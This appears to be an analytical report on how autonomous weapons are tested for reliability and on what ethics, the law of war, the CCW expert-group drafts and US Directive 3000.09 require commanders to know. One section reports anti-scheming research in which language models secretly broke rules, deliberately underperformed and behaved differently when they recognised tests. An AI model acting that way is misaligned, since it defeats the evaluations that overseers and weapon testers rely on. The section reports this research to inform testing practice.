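Correcting each fault as it appears does not show that a weapon is reliable either. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and correcting each one improves reliability less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command-and-control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time the system could then be expected to run before failing. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70.

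Despite these limits, testing can still work for some purposes. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. An army can launch 299 munitions if it is willing to pay for them. Rare but terrible errors are harder to test for. If 10,000 munitions each encountered 40 civilian vehicles, there would be 400,000 encounters. Showing that the software attacks in at most one of every 400,000 would take about 1.2 million independent encounters without a mistake, and successive pictures of the same tractor are not independent.

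### Simulation

Simulated launches are cheap enough to run in such numbers. When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. But a simulation's results apply to real launches only as far as the simulation matches reality. If it leaves out the way mud hides a tank's tracks, more runs won't reveal the errors that mud causes.

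Testers can check the simulation by recreating real launches in it and comparing the outcomes. A real launch can fail only if the simulated one also fails or if the two disagree, so

$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{disagreement})$$

Suppose the munition never fails in simulation, and simulated and real outcomes agree in all 59 launches that the testers compare. By the zero-failure formula, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the two agree at least 95 per cent of the time, so they have shown a real reliability of only 95 per cent. They would need 299 matching launches to show 99 per cent, the same number as without the simulation.

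A simulation therefore reduces the number of real launches needed only if engineers have some other reason to believe it is accurate, such as a good understanding of the camera and of how light behaves in fog. Relying on the simulation then means relying on a prior. Simulation is better at finding failures than at showing that there are none. Testers can simulate thousands of combinations of light, weather and vehicle, then use their real launches to test the combinations in which the simulated munition failed.

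### Weapons that can recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a weapon would respond to the same scene in the same way on a test range and in war. This assumption is mostly reasonable for the munition in the running example, which only labels pictures, although its network might respond to something peculiar to the range, such as the colour of the grass. The assumption is less reasonable for a weapon that uses a large general model, like those behind chatbots, to interpret its orders or plan its search.

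In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The researchers measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test, and then trained the models to avoid them. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often included statements that they might be undergoing an evaluation. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so they couldn't rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

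Later that month, Anthropic reported an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising tests. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often. According to the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

None of these experiments involved a weapon, and many of their scenarios were artificial, which may have made them easy to recognise as tests. A model could also recognise a test without behaving differently. But if it does behave differently, more launches on the same range won't help, because they show only how the weapon behaves when it is tested. Testers would have to make trials hard to distinguish from real missions, or vary the signs of a test and see whether the weapon's behaviour changes. The army could also restrict the general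 model to planning routes and leave the choice of targets to simpler software that can't recognise a test.

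## How reliable must an autonomous weapon be?

Tests can show how often a munition fails, but someone still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. That depends partly on where the army uses the munition. With the same recognition software, about five attacks in six might hit military vehicles in one area and only one in three in another. The acceptable rate also depends on what the army would use instead, since a munition may be safer for civilians than artillery but more dangerous than a good anti-tank crew.

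### Can weapons tell lawful targets from unlawful ones?

Critics have long argued that autonomous weapons cannot reliably distinguish lawful targets from the people and objects that attackers must spare. The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, gives three reasons. Sensors may reveal that something is a human being, but not much more. Programmers would need a precise definition of "civilian", but the law defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Machines also lack common sense and awareness of the battlefield. The Harpy, for example, checks radar signals against a database of friendly ones, but it can't distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

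Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that a weapon would have to judge people's intentions from clues such as tone of voice and body language, and that it wasn't credible to assume anyone would solve this problem. Its *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) adds that intentions are crucial when fighters don't wear uniforms.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, makes a narrower objection. He grants that existing systems can tell a tank from civilian cars and lorries, but doubts that they can recognise surrender. A munition that labelled every vehicle correctly could still attack a tank whose crew had climbed out with their hands up. Signals of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, and some are fake. If the munition broke off whenever it detected raised hands, enemy soldiers could raise theirs until it flew away and then resume fighting.

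Sharkey's doubts about sensors are now his most outdated. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, writes that machines can already recognise uniforms and gestures such as laying down arms and raising hands. He also points out that soldiers who surrender have to show it clearly, so a weapon needn't read their minds. But a commander would still need to know how often a particular munition recognises raised hands from the air, through smoke.

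### Reliable at what, where and in whose hands?

In an earlier article, *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), Wood argues that it makes little sense to ask whether a weapon is reliable in general, because reliability depends on the weapon, the task, the place and the user together. Even a rifle may jam more often in a temperate forest than in a laboratory, more often still in a swamp, and most often in a sandy desert. But a trained marine who knows to clear sand from the rifle may achieve more with it in the desert than a random person would in the laboratory.

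Wood's second example is the anti-radiation missile, which generally homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view and can't tell civilian sources from military ones. If a crew fires it where there are both, it may destroy a civilian radar while working as its designers intended. Wood says such missiles "predictably misbehave", and he blames the people who used them negligently.

This is a good reply to the claim that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to use anywhere. Sharkey is right about the Harpy's limits, but they do no harm where every radar is military. The reply also puts much of the burden on the user, because Wood expects combatants to know what a weapon does well and badly, and when it is likely to attack anything civilian. This can be harder than checking a rifle for sand, since a munition's operator may have no way of seeing that a radar is on a school.

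How much users can check depends on the weapon. Sparrow thinks a weapon's inability to recognise surrender may not matter if the person launching it can check for surrender instead. He doubts this is possible for weapons that loiter for a long time or have a lot of freedom to choose their targets. A crew who can see a tank can check just before firing a missile that arrives in ten seconds, but the operator of the loitering munition cannot check so close to the strike.

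Wood holds handlers responsible for what their weapons do, but Sharkey thinks it would be unfair to blame the commander for what may be the fault of a programmer, a manufacturer or the officials who approved the weapon. It seems reasonable to hold users responsible for risks they knew about or could have discovered. A crew who launch a munition over a harvest despite a warning in the manual that it attacks harvesters are to blame, but if nobody tested it on harvesters, most of the blame belongs to others.

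### One recogniser in two areas

Suppose the munition's software detects 95 per cent of the military vehicles it sees and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilian ones. In the first area there are 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. The software flags 95 military vehicles and 18 civilian ones, so the share of flagged vehicles that are military is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 18} \approx 0.84$$

In the second area only 10 of the 1,000 vehicles are military. On average, the software flags 9.5 of these and 19.8 civilian vehicles, and the share falls to

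$$\frac{9.5}{9.5 + 19.8} \approx 0.32$$

A munition that attacks the first vehicle it flags would therefore hit a military vehicle about 84 per cent of the time in the first area, but only 32 per cent of the time in the second. The difference comes entirely from the traffic, since the software, camera and weather are the same. If the enemy's vehicles left both areas before the launch, every attack would be on a civilian vehicle.

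To get back to 84 per cent in the second area, the developers would have to cut the rate of false flags from 2 per cent to about 0.18 per cent. Alternatively, the army could limit where it uses the munition. If fewer than about one vehicle in 50 is military, most attacks will hit civilian vehicles, so a cautious rule might forbid launches unless reconnaissance shows that at least one in ten is military.

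The example supports Wood's view that a weapon's reliability depends on where it is used. It also shows that operators need to know what proportion of the vehicles in an area are military. Tests of the weapon cannot tell them this, because the proportion depends on the area and the enemy can change it.

### Better than a human soldier

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), is convinced that robots can behave more ethically in war than human soldiers, though he doesn't expect them to behave perfectly. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It also doesn't have to feel fear or anger, and it can avoid the human tendency to ignore evidence that contradicts expectations, which Arkin suggests contributed to the Vincennes disaster.

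Arkin cites a 2006 US military survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

These are good reasons to worry about soldiers, but they don't show that machines are better at identifying targets. The survey covered soldiers' attitudes and misconduct, not how often they misidentify targets. Arkin himself lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain. Sharkey objects that Arkin's proposed ethical software would rely entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet developed. Arkin later favoured a moratorium until people could agree on definitions and establish whether such weapons had humanitarian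 benefits. He was not opposed to a ban if the weapons could not reduce civilian casualties.

How reliable a weapon must be also depends on which standard of human performance it has to match. In discussing surrender, Sparrow distinguishes how soldiers actually perform from how they would perform if they made every reasonable effort. If the standard is actual performance, a weapon can pass more easily when soldiers become careless. Sparrow thinks this standard suits people who care only about reducing the harm of war, whereas those who think we owe something to each person who surrenders should demand at least the reasonable-effort standard. He adds that machines should arguably be nearly perfect, since their abilities have no obvious upper limit.

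### Better than the weapon it replaces

Wood would compare people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones, and he objects to comparing machines directly with people. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, he imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and an office building next door. He assumes that the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone in the command centre and might damage the offices. An autonomous drone with a gun would kill all the soldiers. It would probably also kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

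Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone and would be wrong to choose the bomb, which would kill more civilians. One might object that the bomb kills civilians as a side effect, whereas the drone picks them out as targets. Wood replies that the attacker is aiming at the command centre in both cases, and that a bomb can't distinguish between people.

The conclusion depends heavily on the choice of alternatives. The attacker might also be able to wait until the cleaners have gone home, send soldiers, or leave the building alone. A cheap munition may also lead an army to make attacks it would not otherwise have made, and any civilian deaths in those attacks are additional.

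### A fixed ceiling on civilian harm

A third approach sets a limit on wrongful killings that doesn't depend on how soldiers behave or which other weapons are available. The strictest limit would be zero. Simpson and Müller argue from the ethics of imposing risks that some malfunctions in a robot's use of lethal force could be permissible. If they are right, the limit can be above zero, but someone has to choose a number.

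The same weapon can meet one of the three standards and fail another. Suppose an army wants to destroy ten tanks near a village. It expects an anti-tank crew to kill one civilian, autonomous munitions to kill two, and artillery to kill six. The munitions would kill more civilians than the crew, so they fail Arkin's standard. They meet Wood's if they replace artillery, but not if they replace the crew. A ceiling of one civilian death for every ten tanks would rule them out in either case.

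If this ceiling applied only to autonomous weapons, and no crew was available, the army might use artillery and kill four more people. If it applied to all weapons, the army would have to wait for a crew or leave the tanks alone.

For a single attack, comparing the weapon with the one it replaces is the most sensible of the three, provided that waiting and not attacking count as alternatives. The comparison is less useful for a whole campaign. If a new munition kills half as many civilians per attack as the old weapon, but the army makes ten times as many attacks, five times as many civilians will die. Under a ceiling on total harm, someone would at least have to notice the increase.

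### Missed targets and wrongful attacks

A single accuracy score treats a missed tank and an attack on a tractor as equally bad. In the second area of the earlier example, the software labels about 98 per cent of vehicles correctly. A munition that never attacked anything would score higher, at 99 per cent, because 990 of the 1,000 vehicles are civilian.

Armies can often trade one error for the other by changing how close a match the software requires before it attacks. Suppose a stricter setting detects only 70 per cent of military vehicles but wrongly flags just 0.1 per cent of civilian ones. The average results for 1,000 vehicles would be:

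| Area and setting | Military vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flagged vehicles that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 military, ordinary setting | 5 | 18 | 84% |
| 100 military, strict setting | 30 | 0.9 | 99% |
| 10 military, ordinary setting | 0.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 10 military, strict setting | 3 | 1.0 | 88% |

In the second area, the strict setting misses 2.5 more military vehicles than the ordinary setting but spares about 19 civilian ones. An army would prefer the ordinary setting there only if it considered a missed military vehicle more than seven times as bad as a wrongful attack. In the first area, the strict setting misses 25 more military vehicles and spares about 17 civilian ones, so it is better only if a wrongful attack is at least about one and a half times as bad as a miss.

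Wrongful attacks usually deserve much more weight than missed targets, because an army can often attack a missed tank later, and nobody can undo a farmer's death. Arkin's point about self-protection also supports this weighting, since holding fire may get a soldier killed but may only waste a munition's flight. However, a missed tank may go on to kill soldiers, or civilians if it is shelling a town, so the right setting may differ between missions.

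Similar reasoning applies to wars in which fighters look like civilians. Wood suggests that a conservative weapon would treat everyone as a civilian until conclusive evidence showed that they were taking a direct part in the fighting. It would miss many lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by telephone, because their actions are hard to recognise.

### Are bizarre errors worse?

One weapon might make stranger mistakes than another, even if both wrongly attack civilians equally often. Sharkey warns that a machine can go wrong "in a way that no human ever would". A tired soldier may mistake a tractor for a tank at dusk, but a munition might attack a haystack or a bus in broad daylight.

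The strangeness of a network's errors makes no difference to the victims. It matters mainly because a crew can plan around a camera that fails in fog, but not around errors that follow no known pattern. Civilians can't plan around such errors either, because they can stay away from tanks but can't know what else a network will mistake for one.

Some errors that look bizarre have simple explanations. Wood notes that certain anti-tank weapons search for particular sounds or ground vibrations, and so may attack farm machinery. Once a crew knows this, the error is no harder to avoid than an ordinary one.

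A bizarre error can also do more damage than a human one. A soldier who mistook a bus for a tank would probably stop firing when the passengers ran out, but a munition destroys itself when it hits, so it can't correct the mistake. Others with the same software may also be attacking other buses. It therefore makes sense to limit the worst plausible outcome as well as the error rate, for example by launching only a few munitions at a time.

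### Would perfect reliability be enough?

Some objections would remain even if an autonomous weapon never attacked the wrong target. Heyns (2017) separates whether autonomous weapons can select targets lawfully from whether using them against people violates human dignity. Human Rights Watch argues that it does, because machines can't understand the value of a life and their algorithms reduce people to data points. It wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those that operate without meaningful human control. The first ban might not cover a munition that attacks only tanks, even though tanks usually have people inside.

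Others doubt that autonomous weapons are special in this respect. Amanda Sharkey (2018) concludes that they can violate human dignity in several ways, but so can other weapons and technologies. She advises critics of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted weapons, fail to show respect for enemy combatants or even show disrespect. *Robots and Respect* (2016) calls this distinction illusory. An artillery shell doesn't understand the value of a life either, though its crew may have chosen a particular target, which the operator of an autonomous munition has not.

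Better reliability can help answer these objections only if they are not absolute. If it is always wrong to let a machine select a person to kill, test results and the number of lives saved are irrelevant. But if the loss of dignity is one serious harm among others, a weapon that spared many civilians might still be justified, and its error rate would matter a great deal.

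## What does the law of war require commanders to know?

The law of war requires commanders to foresee roughly what a weapon will do to civilians where they use it. It does not require them to know how the weapon works, and it sets no maximum failure rate. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it, but most lawyers regard its main rules on attacks as customary law, which binds every state.

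Many governments want to add a duty to understand autonomous weapons, and have pursued it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

### Indiscriminate attacks

Article 51 of the Protocol bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not aim it at a specific military target, uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at one, or uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. It is also indiscriminate if the attacker should expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

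All these tests are about a weapon's effects. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, a leader of the Croatian Serbs, partly for his forces' rocket attacks on Zagreb. The judges found that the rockets, fired from near their maximum range, could not hit specific targets. They had to know how widely the rockets scattered, but not how the motors worked. The same rockets might have been lawful against troops in open country.

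Similarly, the loitering munition would not be unlawful just because nobody can understand its neural network, but it could be unlawful in places where its effects are too hard to limit. With the recognition software described earlier, 84 per cent of attacks hit military vehicles in one area and only 32 per cent in another. A commander would find it hard to defend a launch in the second area, but Article 51 sets no percentage below which use becomes unlawful.

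It is also debatable whether the operator aims the munition at a specific target. If reconnaissance has just found a company of tanks in the search area, the operator can plausibly say that those tanks are the target. If nobody knows whether the area contains any tanks, the operator has done little more than choose a search area.

### Precautions in attack

Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to minimize civilian harm when choosing weapons and methods, and cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a crew under fire may check less than staff with a week to plan.

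Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Most checking therefore has to happen before launch, and the results go out of date while the munition circles. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to civilian use by the time of the strike. A tank rarely changes status this way, although its crew may surrender.

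The duty to cancel creates a similar difficulty. Without a radio link, the munition can't be recalled, and it may circle for an hour as refugees enter the area. An artillery shell can't be recalled either, but it lands soon after firing. A commander who launches the munition without a link therefore needs to know more about who might arrive, or has to set a shorter time limit.

Choosing between weapons requires some idea of how often each one goes wrong. Suppose a commander wants to launch ten munitions, and each has a 4 per cent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle during its search. If the searches are independent, the chance of at least one such attack is

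$$1 - (1 - 0.04)^{10} \approx 0.34$$

Article 57 leaves the commander to judge whether a one-in-three risk is acceptable, given the target and the alternatives. It also isn't clear which rule applies. The ban on excessive harm covers incidental harm, such as damage to a house beside the target, but the munition would attack the tractor itself by mistake. It seems most sensible to count such mistakes as expected harm if the test results made them foreseeable. Otherwise, a commander's assessment could omit errors that testers had measured.

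At the treaty talks in September 2026, a speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security said that predictability is not a separate legal requirement. The speaker added that the rules on precautions and proportionality presume that people can foresee an attack's effects, so nobody can follow them with a weapon whose effects are unforeseeable. These remarks come from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which is an automatic transcript, not an official record.

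### Judging a commander afterwards

Courts judge commanders on the information available to them at the time, even if it later turns out to be wrong. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating part of northern Norway during a retreat. He had believed Soviet troops were close behind. They weren't, but the judges accepted that he could honestly have concluded this from what he knew.

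A commander also has to make reasonable use of the available information. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander who ignored a manual's warning about harvesters would probably fail this test. A commander who launched the munition after good results over farmland would probably pass, even if it then attacked an unfamiliar type of harvester.

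A commander whose manual doesn't mention farmland is harder to judge. The manual gives no reason to think the munition is either dangerous or safe there. A reasonable commander ought to notice the gap and ask about it, or launch somewhere else. The law allows decisions on imperfect information, but it still requires an assessment, and a commander who launched there without asking would have nothing to base one on.

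This standard is fair to individuals but can leave civilians poorly protected. If an army tells its commanders little about a weapon's faults, they may all act reasonably while the weapon keeps killing civilians. The state may still be responsible even if no individual has committed a crime, but holding it responsible afterwards does not help the people already killed.

### Weapon review

Article 36 applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no method, number of tests or pass mark, and states need not publish their findings.

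Reviewers must also judge the weapon's effects, but they are much better placed than commanders to use design knowledge. They may have months to look for gaps in the training pictures, and can then order tests to cover those gaps. Because the review covers "some or all circumstances", they can instead approve the munition only for conditions the pictures cover.

Ukraine told the expert group that reviews are especially important for technologies whose capabilities people cannot fully understand. Türkiye objected to draft wording taken from Article 36 because it has not joined the Protocol. Ukraine responded to such objections by saying that some states outside the Protocol have effective reviews, while some inside it have none.

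Software updates make it harder to say when a weapon needs another review. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* calls for a review of any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Spain defended such a rule as a safeguard, but the United States said it could not accept the version in the September draft, according to the UN transcript of the following day's session. Brazil thought the rule was absolutely central and suggested a compromise, based on earlier American wording, that would focus on substantial changes to the circumstances in which people can lawfully use the weapon.

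Brazil's compromise would suit machine-learning software well. If an update made the munition better at avoiding tractors but worse at recognising buses, a commander might no longer be able to launch it lawfully near a main road.

### Trust and control

In *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, Tim McFarland contrasts developers, who usually talk about trust, with lawyers and diplomats, who usually talk about control. Developers want to make a system trustworthy and to match people's trust to what it can do, and they accept that some of its behaviour will remain uncertain. Lawyers and diplomats ask whether people can reliably guide a weapon or keep its behaviour within tight limits. A 2021 summary by the expert group's chair mentioned limits on area and time, a required degree of predictability, training, and the ability to switch a weapon off. McFarland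 finds the idea of relying on trust almost absent from such discussions.

He adds that existing law contains almost nothing on what relationship people must have with their weapons. In research on organisations, one view is that trust and control are substitutes, so people who trust something less need to control it more, and another is that they support each other.

The munition example is consistent with both views. In the earlier case, a search area with 40 civilian vehicles carried a 4 per cent chance of a wrongful attack. If the operator shrinks the area until it contains only four of them, the chance falls to about 0.4 per cent. Software that made a tenth as many mistakes would lower the chance equally, but showing that it was this reliable would take about ten times as many tests without a mistake. Tighter control can therefore replace a great deal of evidence about reliability.

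Control also depends on trust, because confining the munition to a smaller area protects nobody if its navigation fails. However, navigation is easier to check than the network that recognises tanks.

McFarland proposes that legal control set limits without intruding too far into how armed forces meet them, and that designers make sure operators never have to trust a system beyond those limits. He would also have lawyers define the limits in terms that suit the way people trust machines, which would affect weapon reviews and accountability. A rule such as "do not launch where more than five civilian vehicles are likely to be present" would fit this proposal better than a general demand for human control, because testers could report how the munition performs under it. An operator following this rule would still need to know what the munition does if one of the civilian vehicles is a school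 bus.

### What the Red Cross means by unpredictable

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons in November 2026 but did not specify who must be able to predict their effects. Its working paper from that August and the expert group's drafts suggest that the commander and operator must, and that an engineer's ability to do so would not be enough. The ICRC supports a draft rule against using autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Another measure in the December draft refers to effects that "those responsible for their use" can adequately anticipate.

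On this reading, the ban would not cover every weapon with opaque software. The munition could be lawful over a desert but unlawful over a town, though its network is equally opaque in both. The ICRC thinks this rule, combined with requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, puts the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. It also wants tests in "realistic and variable operational environments".

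The ICRC would go beyond existing law by prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also worries that police forces or criminals might acquire them. It would allow autonomous weapons to target objects only if they are military by nature, such as tanks, warships or military radars. Commanders would then not need to predict whether a bus will still be carrying soldiers in an hour.

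### The words in the draft

The experts changed their minds several times about what users should know. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records complaints that the draft no longer included agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability. That wording returned in the July 2026 version, one of two drafts of the final report that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists for that summer.

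| Draft | Wording about knowledge |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Users must be able to anticipate and limit effects; testing and training should ensure that people understand a weapon's "capabilities and limitations"; interfaces should be "understandable" |
| July 2026 | Adds requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |
| 3 September 2026 | Keeps "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable", with "adequately" before "reliable", but drops "explainable" |

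The group settled its remaining disputes in informal meetings before adopting a final report on 4 September, so the wording may have changed again.

None of these drafts clearly required anyone to understand a weapon's internal workings. A speaker from Nottingham University wanted to restore explainability, but defined it as understanding a system's "inputs, outputs, behavior, and performance" under foreseeable conditions. An operator could gain that understanding from good test results and training. The British delegation interpreted traceability as closer to design knowledge, including being able to reconstruct the origin of a system's data and the logic behind its decisions.

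The December draft also contained several controls in McFarland's sense. It called for limits on a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of attacks. It would also have prevented a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in the field. That rule would address Roff and Danks's main worry, which is weapons that learn.

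Even the definition of an autonomous weapon depends partly on what people know about the target. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said on 4 September that the group understood the definition to cover a weapon that chooses its targets from a category that personnel have picked. By implication, it may not cover a weapon that they send against a particular formation they have already identified. The loitering munition would be inside the definition, but a swarm sent after a known column of tanks might not be.

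### For and against a duty to understand

The sharpest dispute was over the paragraph on reliability, predictability and traceability. Mexico, Spain, Peru, Ukraine, Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland and Belgium wanted to keep it. The Swiss delegate asked how a state that could not predict the effects of its own weapons could comply with the law of war, for instance when assessing collateral damage. Pakistan argued that holding people accountable requires being able to trace what a weapon did. Ukraine, which is fighting a war, thought the paragraph was common sense because any responsible user would want a reliable and predictable weapon.

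Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) describes users' "functional understanding" of a weapon as a key component of meaningful human control. In September the campaign objected to the removal of the word "explainable", and Austria, Pakistan, Peru and Chile also regretted its removal.

The United States preferred to delete the paragraph and had particular concerns about its terminology. It was still willing to work with a requirement that people understand a weapon's capabilities, but wanted the text to state that the purpose was to promote compliance with the law of war. Israel supported deletion because it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to the law. It objected especially to "traceable".

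Türkiye wanted to qualify the wording rather than delete it. Its delegate said absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn, and nobody could guarantee it for any complex system or for a human operator. Australia, Singapore and Japan also wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently". The British delegation noted that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, though they are widely used as technical terms. It would have kept explainability, which disappeared from the text the next day.

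The two sides were closer than these positions suggest, since Pakistan also said it was not seeking absolute predictability. But "adequately" doesn't specify how reliable a weapon must be. The speaker from Nottingham complained that the standard was unclear, and a commander would indeed be unable to tell whether 95 per cent reliability was adequate.

The Utrecht speaker suggested writing the substance of the disputed words into other paragraphs, so that it would remain if the paragraph containing them were deleted. For traceability, the text could require states to keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned. Such a rule would help investigators without requiring anyone to explain a neural network.

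Secrecy is another reason for resistance. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data. An army could still demand both from its own supplier, but other governments would have to rely on the army's account of what its inspectors found.

### What states decided in late 2026

The expert group adopted its report by consensus, its chair later told a United Nations committee. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the number of countries as 128. The report offered elements of a possible instrument but left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate based on the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

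In its previous session, the UN General Assembly had also called on the CCW's members to complete the group's work "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another resolution with the support of 163 states. Anews reported that the Red Cross described it as a call to negotiate an instrument. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's resolutions in December, but such resolutions do not bind states.

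The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

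About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, says that Russia drew out the talks to obstruct tighter limits. Ukraine was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol. Lex International, which follows the talks, also counted India among the main opponents of negotiations and Brazil, Ireland and Norway among the supporters, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*.

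Because the CCW works by consensus, any one of its 128 members can block a duty to understand. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officers therefore think states should be prepared to consider a separate process. Such a process produced the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the United States and Russia never joined it.

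## What do military rules on reliability now demand?

While the treaty talks continue, each state decides for itself how reliable its autonomous weapons must be. American rules require realistic testing and some knowledge of how the makers built a weapon, but the main directive sets no maximum failure rate. Several 2026 orders push the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, to field weapons faster.

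### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's current Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which are attacks on people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target. An attack on a harvester would count even if the munition's software worked as its developers built it. The directive's definition of failure includes operators' mistakes, jamming, decoys and situations that nobody anticipated, so the munition would also have failed if enemy netting defeated it.

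| Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Realistic tests against enemies who adapt | Track record |
| Further tests after changes to the weapon | Track record |
| Technology and data that relevant staff can audit and explain | Design knowledge |
| Staff who understand how the makers developed the AI | Design knowledge |
| Operators and commanders who understand what the weapon can and cannot do | Mostly track record |
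| Attacks that stay within the intended time and area | Neither: a limit on behaviour, which tests can check |
| A way to deactivate a weapon that misbehaves | Neither: a form of control |

The directive's best-known rule, that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", also requires neither. The 2023 revision left this phrase unchanged, and it has been central to the American position at the United Nations (Scharre, 2023).

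Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions and against enemies who take practicable countermeasures. For the munition, testers would need a team to play the enemy and change its methods after seeing what worked. Such trials don't yield a reliability figure, so officials still have to judge how much confidence is sufficient.

The directive gives commanders little help in deciding whether a weapon is reliable enough. The standard of testing it requires depends on the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a munition for use near villages needs stronger evidence than one for use at sea. It also makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but sets none itself. Officials must reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission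 objectives", and a commander could not tell from this whether one wrongful attack in 100 launches was acceptable.

After the first round of operational testing, any change requires appropriate tests to check that it has not weakened critical safety features. Each new or revised "operating state" also needs its own tests, a rule that suits software with distinct modes, such as searching and attacking. The general duty to test changes matters more for learned software, because retraining the munition's network could change which vehicles it attacks without changing its modes.

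The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram AI systems. Quick reprogramming makes it easier to correct faults that appear in use. The Pentagon's operational test office decides much of the testing required after a change.

### What people have to understand

The directive requires designs to include technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Because those personnel must be able to explain the technology, the weapon needn't produce explanations such as heat maps or written reasons. The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires relevant staff to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and its development, including data sources and design procedures.

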